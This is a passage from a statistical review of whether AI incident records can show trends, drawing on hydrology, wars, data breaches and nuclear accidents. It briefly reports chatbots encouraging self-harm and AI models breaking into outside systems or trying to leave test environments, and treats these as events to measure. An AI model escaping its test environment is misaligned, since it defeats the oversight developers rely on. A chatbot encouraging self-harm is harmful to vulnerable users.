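On the vehicle data, the labels from news reports matched those from collision reports in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is

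κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is close to no agreement, but the labelling rules made a low score almost certain. The database had no self-driving incident in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were labelled "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the collision series could receive that label, because companies reported at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the labels matched about a third of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.16, which is still poor.

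The labels are also sensitive to small choices. Moving one threshold to half a standard deviation changes 26 of the 128 months in the full series from "unmitigated" to "mitigated". These appear to be the months with exactly one incident.

The paper concludes that experts should assign the phase, with the statistics as one input. As a demonstration, it uses incident reports to identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016, Cruise's in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023, but the researchers already knew this history. A better test would give experts unfamiliar incidents and compare their judgements with a mandatory record they had not seen.

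### Deepfakes without a measure of use

The deepfake model described earlier uses GitHub stars to measure exposure and Google searches to measure media attention. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, a period Abraham and colleagues call "endemic and unmitigated".

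Dividing the same series more finely gives a very different label. From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. But stars had also grown, so the level adjusted for stars was close to its historical average, and the six-phase rules classify those months as "rare and mitigated". A regulator would carry on as before under that label, but would start an investigation under the other. It is not known whether stars grew as fast as actual use, which determines which label is right.

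The model's early years have too few incidents to support much analysis. The paper credits a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a significant fall in risk, based on a comparison of the three months before it with the three months after. The database had about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each three-month window would contain about one incident.

Three standard forecasting methods, fitted to the monthly deepfake counts corrected for late reports, gave forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The highest is more than six times the lowest, which supports the paper's caution about forecasting from counts alone.

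### A narrower question and permission to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues start by making the question more exact. An analyst specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, in the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

- **Tier 1:** a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
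- **Tier 2:** an estimate that combines partial sources and proxies. Incident databases supply a minimum for harm.
- **Tier 3:** a plausible range from experts.
- **Tier 4:** no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The two trends determine the classification.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
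| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't tell which way either trend is going, the answer is "unclassifiable". This happened with AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. In reports by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon's contributors change each year, most breached organisations were of unknown size, and nobody had a count of attempted attacks. So abstaining was sensible, and a forecaster who fitted a line to either series would have been overconfident.

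The categories describe direction, not size. A "mitigating" harm can still be large and growing, as in the paper's main example.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues study conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involve a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

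By one estimate, the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI has reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

For harm, they use OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about self-harm. They read these as implying undesired responses in about 60% of conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Harmful conversations then total about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The change in harm per exposure is

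(4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) ≈ 1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56

Each conversation was therefore a little over half as likely to be harmful as before, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result of 0.55 is about right.

The news-based records give a different impression of the same two years.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
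| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Most of the OECD monitor's matches were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and suicide. The entries come from news stories, which mostly concern deaths, injuries and lawsuits, while the estimate counts bad responses, most of which presumably led to none of these.

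Harm per exposure depends little on user numbers, because the paper calculates harm as exposure multiplied by the share of undesired responses. Dividing by exposure leaves only that share, which fell from 60% in 2024 to an average of 33% in 2025. The "mitigating" result therefore comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which the paper applies to every other company's chatbots. If a companion app popular with teenagers didn't improve, this method would not show that.

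Annual totals also hide large changes within 2025. The same inputs imply roughly 650,000 harmful conversations in July and 130,000 in December, about as many as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and fall within one period. A forecast for 2026 would be about 1.5 million harmful conversations if it extended December's pace, but 4 million if it repeated the 2025 total.

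The paper gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". It assumes a 95% chance that the true value of each harm total is between half and double the estimate. For exposure, it uses a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. Both factors are rough judgements, not measurements.

Under these assumptions, the probability that harm per exposure fell is about 82%, not 58.6%. The probability that it rose is about 14%, and the rest is for almost no change. The method then multiplies the weight on all four trajectories by the difference between the probabilities of a fall and a rise, about 0.69, to penalise uncertainty about direction.

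The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the analysts calculated one from the other. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the uncertainty about exposure, the probability of a fall increases to about 91%. None of these percentages accounts for the chance that OpenAI's tests may not reflect real conversations well.

### When the reporting rules change

A new reporting law can suddenly raise the incident count even if the amount of harm hasn't changed. The EU AI Act's Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this requirement starts for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys.

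Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law of July 2026 delays sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the main duties for high-risk systems and the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Article 73's reporting duty is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already, but companies may file few reports until the classification rules take effect. Reports could jump on both new dates.

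Forecasters may not see these reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that some will go to the EU's AI Office and others to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and a similar New York law that starts in 2027 apply to only a handful of frontier developers and also don't require public disclosure. These laws will create new incident counts that start near zero, and their early growth will partly reflect companies learning to comply.

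US vehicle crash data already contain such a break. From 16 June 2025, companies no longer had to report a minor crash with damage of $1,000 or less unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or had hit something. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that this was meant to exclude many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. The regulator also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. It keeps the data from before and after the change in separate files.

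The new rule changes the mix of recorded crashes as well as their number. Jang uses the number of times others hit a car as a stand-in for its mileage. That method would now make automated cars look more dangerous, because many of the minor crashes in which others hit them are no longer in the records.

A second example in Mengesha and colleagues spans this break. Reported crashes of automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the paper gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The calculation doesn't adjust for the change in June.

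At the 2024 rate, companies would have reported about 1,760 crashes in 2025. If 60% of the year's miles were driven after the rules changed, the new rules would need to have removed about 70% of later reports to explain the whole shortfall. That share seems too high, but Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the crashes they reviewed serious enough for a possible police report, so the effect could be large. A more reliable comparison would use only crashes that companies had to report under both sets of rules, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

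### Estimating late and missing incidents

Even under constant rules, the latest months look too quiet because some reports have not arrived. Nowcasting corrects for this. If *n* incidents have entered the record after a delay *d*, and a share F(d) normally arrives by then, the estimate of the final count is

n / F(d)

Suppose the record contains 6 incidents from last month, and usually 20% of incidents are recorded within a month. The estimated total for last month is then 30, but chance variation in the count of 6 means the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 65. Abraham and colleagues limit the correction to a factor of five for this kind of reason.

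Reporting delays are hard to measure because the most recent incidents on record are only the ones that were reported quickly. Averaging over them makes reporting look faster than it is. For deepfakes since 2021, the paper finds a median delay of one day, with 97.7% of incidents reported within four months. That median is plausible for the first news article but not for an entry by a small team of editors. A correction that covers only four months will miss the incidents that editors add much later.

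The count for 2023 grew by 21% in the year after it was first published. If the count of 362 for 2025 grew by the same percentage, it would reach about 440. This estimate relies on a single past revision and would be too high if editors have become faster since then.

Nowcasting estimates only incidents that will eventually be recorded. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, tries to estimate the rest. If one list has *n₁* incidents, another has *n₂*, and *m* are on both, the estimated total is

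N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, one list has 200 incidents, another has 500, and 100 appear on both. The second list contains half of the incidents on the first, so if it also contains half of all incidents, there are 1,000 in total. The two lists together cover 600 different incidents, which leaves 400 that are on neither.

The estimate requires the lists to be independent, but the two main AI records are not. Mengesha and colleagues note that they probably share many of their news sources, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other. This makes the estimate too low. If the second list includes half of the incidents on the first but only a quarter of all others, the true total in the example is 1,800.

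Duplicate entries cause the opposite error. If the OECD monitor splits one event into several entries and the analyst doesn't merge them, *n₂* is too high. Failing to recognise 20 of the 100 shared incidents would also raise the estimate, from 1,000 to 1,250. Correcting these errors doesn't help with incidents that no journalist could discover, such as a harmful conversation that the user never mentions to anyone. A third list from court filings or insurance claims would help because its errors would depend less on news coverage.

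### When a stable bias cancels

An incomplete record can still show a trend if it is equally incomplete each year. If a database always catches 5% of incidents, a doubled count means that incidents have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that classifications are more robust than the individual estimates behind them, provided the measurement method stays fixed.

The argument is correct, but its condition is hard to meet when the share of incidents reported is small. Survey research cited in the paper found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a US consumer organisation). If that rose to 6%, complaints would increase by 25% with no additional fraud. Better reporting could enlarge a database that catches 60% of incidents by at most two thirds, but one that catches 5% could grow to as much as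 20 times its size.

Mengesha and colleagues also list six filters that an AI incident must pass before it enters a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If 60% of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, 4.7% of all incidents enter the database. If 65% pass each filter, 7.5% do. The count would then rise by about 60% with no change in the number of incidents, which is more than the AI Incident Database grew in either of the last two years.

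Even if a record includes a constant share of each kind of incident, its total can grow at a different rate from the true total when the mix of incidents changes. Suppose the record includes half of all vehicle incidents and 1% of scams. In the first year there are 100 vehicle incidents and 10,000 scams, so the record has 150 entries. In the second year there are 50 vehicle incidents and 15,000 scams, so it has 175. The number of entries rose by 17%, while the number of incidents rose by 49%.

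The mix of recorded AI incidents has changed a lot. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database, shows the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Scams are probably among the most underreported harms, so reporting bias may well make the total understate how fast they are growing rather than exaggerate it.

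Gaps in reporting are most likely to cancel out when comparing counts of one narrow kind of incident over a short period, with the same rules and the same people collecting the data. Comparing reports of police-recorded robotaxi injuries in two consecutive years comes close to meeting these conditions. A comparison of all AI incidents in 2022 and 2025 is far from meeting them, because generative AI, the editors' methods and public interest all changed in between.

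For some purposes, the bias doesn't need to cancel. Someone betting on how many incidents the AI Incident Database will list for 2027 has to forecast the editors' behaviour as well as the incidents themselves, and past counts reflect both. But the same forecast is a poor basis for deciding how much insurance a hospital needs.

### Data that would settle the question

The most direct way to measure reporting would be to match individual events instead of monthly totals. A researcher could take the 793 collision reports in California's records for the vehicle comparison and check what share of the collisions are in the AI Incident Database, by year and severity. If that share stayed the same for crashes of similar severity, the news-based count would be a usable guide to trends in that field. If it doubled, the researcher could work out how much of the rise came from increased reporting and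 remove it. Repeating this with hospital incident systems, bank fraud files and developers' own logs would show whether reporting has changed in the same way elsewhere.

Databases would also need to publish the date they added each entry and old versions of the record, so that nowcasters could see how long each incident really took to be added. Rerunning the same search and classifier over several years of news would remove the effect of changes in editors' methods, but changes in how journalists work would still affect the count.

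Use is harder to measure because companies rarely have to disclose it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for miles driven or number of vehicles. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to collect mileage routinely because it designed the system to find defects, not to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency is planning a permanent regulation, which could add mileage data or cause another break in the series.

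*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. These details are sensitive, so voluntary databases usually lack them. Pan and colleagues want such records to include hours of work and software versions, which would add a measure of how much each system was used.

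Most harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm never become news. To measure them directly, each large chatbot company could have independent reviewers apply the same standard each month to a random sample of real conversations about self-harm. If 1% of these conversations were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would measure that share to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the company published the share along with the total number of conversations about self-harm, readers could tell whether the chatbot was becoming safer and whether total harm was rising.

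## Can a short record show a trend?

Even if people reported every incident and use stayed level, a short record could hide a real change in risk. Suppose a chatbot has ten incidents in one year and five in the next. If the rate is the same in both years, each of the 15 incidents is equally likely to fall in either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to five, in either direction, is

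2 × P(at most 5 heads in 15 tosses) = 2 × 4,944/32,768 ≈ 0.30

Statisticians call this a two-sided p-value, and by convention they call a change significant if the p-value is below 0.05. After a year with ten incidents, the next year's count would have to fall to two or rise to 23 to meet that standard. If the expected number of incidents halves from ten to five, the test's chance of detecting the change, called its power, is only about 20%.

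### Clustering and annual counts

Clustering makes trends harder to see, and collecting more incidents doesn't necessarily help. In the negative binomial model from earlier sections, chance variation in the logarithm of a year's count has a variance of roughly

1/λ + 1/*r*

The first term shrinks as the expected count λ grows, but the second, which reflects clustering, doesn't. With λ = 362 and *r* = 10, the sum is about 0.103. A Poisson process with ten incidents a year would have nearly the same variance, so 362 clustered incidents a year show a trend about as well as ten independent ones.

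The *r* of 10 was invented, but it is not extreme. The deepfake model described earlier has a monthly *r* of about 0.67. If months are independent, its yearly *r* is 12 × 0.67, or about 8.

With *r* = 10, an annual count has to change by a factor of about 2.4 before the difference between two years is significant, however many incidents there are. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55, which gives a p-value of about 0.33. The rise from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025 gives a p-value of about 0.05. A fourth year of growth at the same pace would make the trend clearly significant. Steady growth of 10% a year, however, would take ten or eleven years to detect with 80% power. A short record can therefore show very fast growth in recorded incidents, but not slow growth.

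### The defence of stationary models

Some hydrologists never accepted the 2008 claim that stationarity was dead. They agree that rivers and climates change but doubt that fitting a trend to a short record improves forecasts.

Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, studied long-term persistence, in which wet years tend to follow wet years and the influence of the past fades very slowly. They measure its strength with a number, *d*, which is 0 when there is no persistence of this kind. For a 663-year record of the Nile, *d* is about 0.39. With *d* = 0.35, the correlation is 0.54 between neighbouring years and about 0.27 between years a decade apart. In a short-memory process with the same correlation between neighbours, the correlation after a decade would be 0.002. In one common model of persistence, a century of data with *d* = 0.35 gives an estimate of the long-run average about as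 precise as four independent years would.

Cohn and Lins simulated series with persistence but no trend and applied the usual test, which fits a straight line and assumes independent errors. With the persistence parameter *d* around 0.35, the test found a significant trend about half the time instead of 5%. Longer series did not lower this rate. An adjusted test that allowed for persistence kept false alarms close to 5%, and when there was no persistence, it detected real trends nearly as often as the usual test.

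Cohn and Lins then tested northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. Every method estimated a similar warming trend, about 0.005°C a year. But the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ when they assumed that years were independent, and 0.07 when they allowed for both short-term and long-term persistence. They concluded that the warming might be natural. There was good reason to think otherwise, but it came from the physics of greenhouse gases, and no choice of trend test could have provided it.

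Lins and Cohn (2011) argued in *Stationarity* that when long-term behaviour is poorly understood, "humility may be more important than physics". They suggested that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one that may not match reality. Longer records help to separate persistence from trend, but *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* warns that even very long records do not guarantee success.

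Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) argue in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* that including a correct trend term reduces a forecast's bias, but estimating that term increases its variance, so the forecaster should check that the reduction in bias justifies the added variance. A trend based on unreliable projections can increase both. They would allow a trend only if a known relationship, supported by data, explains how the process changes over time. Their example of useful knowledge is a record of how much of a river basin has become urban.

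Unpredictable change can be treated as extra variation. Suppose a river's yearly floods vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20, and the average itself shifts at random with a standard deviation of 10. The combined process is stationary, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) argue that a process should be called nonstationary only if the change can be predicted in deterministic terms.

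In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reworked three published nonstationary flood analyses of rivers in North Carolina, New Jersey and the northern plains, adding confidence intervals and examining how much the results depended on the choice of model. When the form of the trend came only from fitting the data, choosing it added so much uncertainty that the nonstationary model might offer no practical improvement on a stationary one. In such cases, they recommended keeping a stationary model, with intervals wide enough to allow for persistence.

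For a straight-line trend with independent errors, the exchange between bias and variance has a simple solution. Compared with forecasting from the past average, fitting a line gives a smaller expected squared error if

true slope > standard error of the estimated slope

A significance test is stricter than this rule because it requires the estimated slope to be at least about twice its standard error. A trend can therefore be worth including in a forecast before it is significant. The rule assumes that the trend will continue, and it is hard to apply because nobody knows the true slope.

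### How often tests detect a real trend

Totaro, Gioia and Iacobellis (2020), in *Numerical investigation on the power of parametric and nonparametric tests*, used simulation to measure the tests' power to detect a trend. They generated annual rainfall maxima from generalized extreme value distributions whose location parameter changed by up to 1 mm a year in either direction. They used records of 30, 50 and 70 years and three values each for the scale and shape parameters, and simulated 2,000 series for each combination.

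The study compared three methods. The Mann–Kendall test checks whether later values tend to rank above earlier ones. The likelihood ratio test compares how well models with and without a trend fit the data. The third method compares the difference between the two models' AIC scores with a threshold set to give a 5% false alarm rate.

Detection rates ranged from about 5% for the weakest trends, no better than the false-alarm rate, to nearly 100% for the strongest. For a wide range of trends in between, they were below the conventional target of 80%, especially when records were short. With heavy-tailed distributions, the Mann–Kendall test's detection rate was almost always below 50%. The likelihood ratio test detected trends more often, but partly because it gave too many false alarms.

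The chance of detecting a trend depends heavily on the length of the record. Suppose the location rises by 0.3 mm a year, which Totaro and colleagues consider weak but climatically important. By a rough calculation for one of the middle settings (a scale of 15 and an exponential tail), the Mann–Kendall test would detect this rise about 12% of the time with 30 years of data, 40% with 50 years and 80% with 70 years. All AI incident databases are much less than 30 years old.

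Model selection can also find trends that don't exist. The likelihood ratio test falsely detected a trend in 6% to 11.5% of 30-year records that had none. Analysts often skip the calibrated threshold and choose the model with the lower AIC. Totaro and colleagues found that this would select a trend in 18% to 26% of trendless 30-year records and 17% to 20% of trendless 70-year records. More data cannot remove the problem, because choosing by AIC adds one needless parameter about 16% of the time even in very large samples.

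Keeping every event above a threshold suits AI incidents better than keeping only annual maxima, but it doesn't avoid these difficulties. In *Assessing the performance of parametric and non‐parametric tests for trend detection*, Amorim and Villarini (2024) found that detecting a trend in such series also depends on the length of the record, the choice of test and how heavy the tail is.

### Wars since 1945

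*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found no clear sign that the process producing wars between states changed from 1823 to 2003. That period includes the decades since 1945, which many historians and political scientists see as a "long peace" in which large wars have become less likely. Clauset compared 95 wars with a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who studied conflict. In the model, wars start at random at a constant rate, and their sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution. The wars fit the model remarkably well.

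Few of the 95 wars were very large, which makes a trend hard to detect. Suppose wars as deadly as the two world wars start once every 50 years on average. A gap of 81 years, from 1945 to 2026, would then occur by chance about 20% of the time. The gap would have to last about 150 years before that chance fell to 5%.

*Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, goes further, concluding from similar research that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That overstates the case, because a quiet period is evidence against a very high rate of war. But the review also quotes a Victorian writer who, before the two world wars, thought wars were clearly becoming rarer because his country had recently gone nearly forty years without one.

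Clauset doesn't treat the stable record as proof that nothing changed, because trends that make war less likely could cancel out trends that make it more likely. AI incident counts could likewise stay flat if better safeguards offset growing use. Clauset also considers adding civil wars to the record. They were about three times as numerous, but their causes may differ.

### Data breaches from 2005 to 2015

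In 2015, industry reports described data breaches as a rapidly worsening problem. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, checked this with 2,253 publicised US breaches from a public list covering about ten years. They modelled the daily number of breaches with a negative binomial distribution and the number of records exposed with heavy-tailed distributions. They allowed the average to follow a curve over time and chose the curve's complexity using a score that penalises extra parameters. For both accidental and malicious breaches, the best model had no trend in number or size.

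The absence of a trend is informative for malicious breaches as a whole, but less so for large ones. The list has about 73 malicious breaches a year, so steady growth of 5% a year would probably have been detected if the days are independent, as the model assumes. But only 93 malicious breaches exposed 500,000 records or more. If these had grown by 10% a year, enough to multiply their rate by about 2.6 in a decade, there would have been only an even chance of detecting the growth.

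Edwards and colleagues also simulated how much annual totals vary when there is no underlying change. One security company had reported large increases between 2012 and 2013. After a correction for one overstated breach, the number of exposed records had risen by 282%. The simulated total rose by that much from one year to the next 17.6% of the time, which is plausible because one enormous breach can account for most of a year's total.

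The paper also reports that a 62% increase in the number of breaches occurred in 14% of simulated transitions, which is hard to believe. Its published daily rates imply an average of about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 16, so a 62% jump should happen less than once in 10,000 transitions. Either the simulation didn't treat days as independent, or the 14% figure is wrong. The fitted model still shows no trend, but it doesn't justify attributing a 62% jump in the count to ordinary chance.

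The list also leaves out breaches that nobody made public. Informal surveys cited in the paper put the share of unreported security incidents at 60% to 89%. If that share changed over the decade, the record could look flat even though the actual number of breaches was rising or falling.

### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear record shows a change large enough to detect. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the damage from each in dollars. For each year since 1970, they divided the number of accidents costing at least $20 million by the number of operating reactors, and they fitted a Poisson regression. The rate per reactor fell significantly over at least 30 years.

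The nuclear industry's record seems to show a different pattern when incidents aren't divided by the number of reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) used an earlier list of incidents and found 0.55 a year before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, 3.6 a year from then until Chernobyl in 1986, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. Much of the early increase came while the number of reactors was growing quickly.

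The trend also depends on the starting year. Regressions that began in 1970 or 1980 showed a highly significant decline, but those that began after 1985 did not. Wheatley and colleagues concluded that the rate had levelled off and recommended an estimate of 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year. The evidence that the rate levelled off is much weaker than the evidence for the earlier decline. Their margin of error implies only about 32 accidents since 1990. If the rate had halved over those 25 years, a test would have missed the decline nearly four times in five.

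The median damage per accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the damage distribution became much heavier. The Fukushima accident of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of the damage since 1946. A comparison of 44 accidents before 1980 with 59 after it gave a p-value of 0.015. That p-value is somewhat too low because the researchers chose the dividing year after noticing a change in the data. More complete reporting of smaller accidents may also have lowered the median.

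Some nuclear experts object that past accidents can't be used to forecast future ones, since operators change their plants after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers also learn from experience. Their results partly support both sides. The accident rate fell for long enough to measure the decline, but a change in severity made earlier losses a poor guide to later ones.

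### When a trend needs no significance test

If a test has a 20% chance of detecting a trend, its failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none. For this reason, Milly and colleagues say engineers should not wait for statistical proof. Totaro and colleagues quote other hydrologists who point out that missing a real trend leaves a society under-prepared, which is often worse than preparing unnecessarily. They suggest limiting the chance of each error to 5%, whereas the usual convention allows a 20% chance of missing a trend and only a 5% chance of a false alarm.

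A forecaster can combine a weak result with outside knowledge by comparing two explanations directly. Suppose incidents rise from five to ten while use stays level. The p-value is again 0.30. If the rate doubled, each incident had a two-thirds chance of falling in the second year, so the evidence favours doubling over no change by

(2/3)¹⁰ × (1/3)⁵ / (1/2)¹⁵ ≈ 2.3

If a much more capable model came out between the two years, a forecaster might have thought, before seeing the rise, that the incident rate was equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same. After the rise, that forecaster should put the probability of doubling at 70%. A forecaster who began at 10% should put it at only 21%. If preparing costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million in losses from a doubled rate, the first forecaster should prepare and the second should not, whether or not the rise was statistically significant.

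Defenders of stationarity can answer that the conclusion depended mostly on the starting probability, so that probability needs a good justification. In their review, *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, Slater, Anderson and colleagues find nonstationary methods valuable mainly when there are good reasons to suspect physically plausible and predictable drivers of change.

AI use meets this condition fairly well over a year or two. A developer can forecast its own traffic, so the model can include exposure without a significance test. Capability is also a plausible driver, but its effect on incidents per use is much harder to predict. A forecaster who can't predict even the direction of that effect has reason to widen the forecast range, as Montanari and Koutsoyiannis recommend, but not to add an upward trend.

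Milly and colleagues note that some critics of nonstationary models would accept wider uncertainty for the future than for the past. Doing so already assumes that the distribution changes. The remaining dispute is whether the evidence also justifies moving the centre of the forecast.

### How many incidents would be enough

For independent incidents in two periods with equal exposure, the number needed depends mainly on the size of the change. If the rate rises by a factor *R*, the share of all incidents expected in the second period is *p* = *R*/(1 + *R*). An 80% chance of detecting the rise requires a total of about

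*n* = [0.98 + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The starting rate in the last column of the table is three incidents in 141,006 runs, from Anthropic's review of its hacking tests.

| Rise in the rate | Incidents for 80% power | Incidents for 95% power | Runs in each period for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 630 | 1,050 | 13 million |
| 50% | 190 | 320 | 3.6 million |
| Doubling | 70 | 110 | 1.1 million |
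| Tripling | 30 | 45 | 340,000 |

If incidents come in small clusters that make the variance twice the mean, all these numbers double. If a whole year's incidents rise and fall together, as in the calculation with *r* = 10, more incidents in the same year help very little, and the forecaster needs more years of data.

As with the full list of data breaches, a few years can show a large change in the number of fake videos and ordinary scams recorded, because hundreds enter the databases each year. The greater uncertainty is whether reporting stayed the same. Incidents involving AI agents and cybersecurity are less common, with 11 new entries from May to July 2026. At that pace there would be 22 in a half-year, and a rise to 44 in the next would be detectable if the incidents were independent. But several may share a cause, as the three in Anthropic's tests did.

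Cases of AI models breaking into outside systems during tests are closer to the large data breaches or the recent nuclear accidents. Reliably detecting a doubling in their rate would take more than a million runs before the change and another million after it. Catastrophes caused by AI resemble the largest wars, but with even fewer past cases. No realistic period of observation would provide 70 of them, so any forecast of a trend has to be based on knowledge of the causes.

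Counting less severe events can partly make up for the shortage of data. Slater and colleagues note that changes in how often events exceed a threshold are usually easier to detect than changes in their magnitude, partly because there are more data. Developers could count a model's failed attempts to leave a test environment as well as its successful ones. This would show a trend sooner, but it would help predict severe incidents only if the two kinds rise and fall together. They did not in the nuclear industry, where accidents became less frequent per reactor and typically cheaper while the worst ones became far more expensive.

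## Do fitted trends predict later incidents?

Forecasters who fit trends and those who distrust fitted trends could settle much of their dispute by publishing forecasts of AI incidents and checking them later, but hardly anyone has done this. One exception is a November 2025 forecast that covers each year up to 2030. Its first two years can already be compared with the record.

### A regression forecast from November 2025

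A project that began at an AI forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson regression to the annual totals of the AI Incident Database. The core of the model is a trend that changes slope in 2021, around the time recorded incidents began to climb:

log μ(t) = α + β₁t + β₂ max(0, t − 2021)

Here μ(t) is the expected count in year *t*. The fitted curve could also bend slightly, and recent years had more weight. The model's only covariate is the calendar year, so it can't separate growing use from growing coverage. Its median forecasts were 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, or about 45% growth a year after 2025.

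The team tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only data from earlier years. They compared it with a baseline that multiplies the mean of the last three years by the average recent growth.

| Year | Count in the team's data | Regression's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Mean | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

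The regression has the lower mean error only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in the other two years. The baseline is also easy to beat when counts are rising, because it adds only one year of growth to a three-year mean that is about two years behind. For 2024, multiplying the 2023 count by that year's growth would have given 227, an error of 12, almost as small as the regression's.

The test also gave the model information that no forecaster had at the time. Someone forecasting 2022 could not have known that 2021 was a turning point. In spring 2024, someone forecasting that year would have seen a count of 123 for 2023, but the model used the revised count of 149.

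The forecast's 90% intervals are even harder to judge. The team adjusted their width until all three test years fell inside, then described them as well calibrated. Even capturing three fresh years would be weak evidence of calibration, because intervals that cover the outcome only half the time would still capture all three one time in eight. In the tests, the width of the intervals averaged 1.7 times the forecast value. The 2030 interval runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, a width of only two thirds of the median forecast, although 2030 is five years away. That range corresponds to average growth of 33% to 53% a year from 2025.

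The team also constrained the model so that its forecast totals cannot fall. The headline 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030 is measured from a base of 215 incidents. The text gives 215 as the count for 2025, but the table lists 215 for 2024 and 302 for 2025. Measured from 302, the increase would be about 4- to 8-fold.

### How the forecast for 2025 turned out

Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents for 2025, 60 more than the median forecast. Growth is a fairer comparison because Stanford HAI also had a higher count for 2024, 233 against the forecasting team's 215. The model forecast 40% growth, and Stanford HAI's count grew by 55%. Applying 40% growth to 233 gives 327 incidents for 2025, about 10% below the 362 counted.

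The figure of 215 probably leaves out incidents that had no risk label, because the team merged the database with a separate file of those labels. An older copy of the database doesn't fully explain the figure, since the AI Index had published 233 earlier in 2025.

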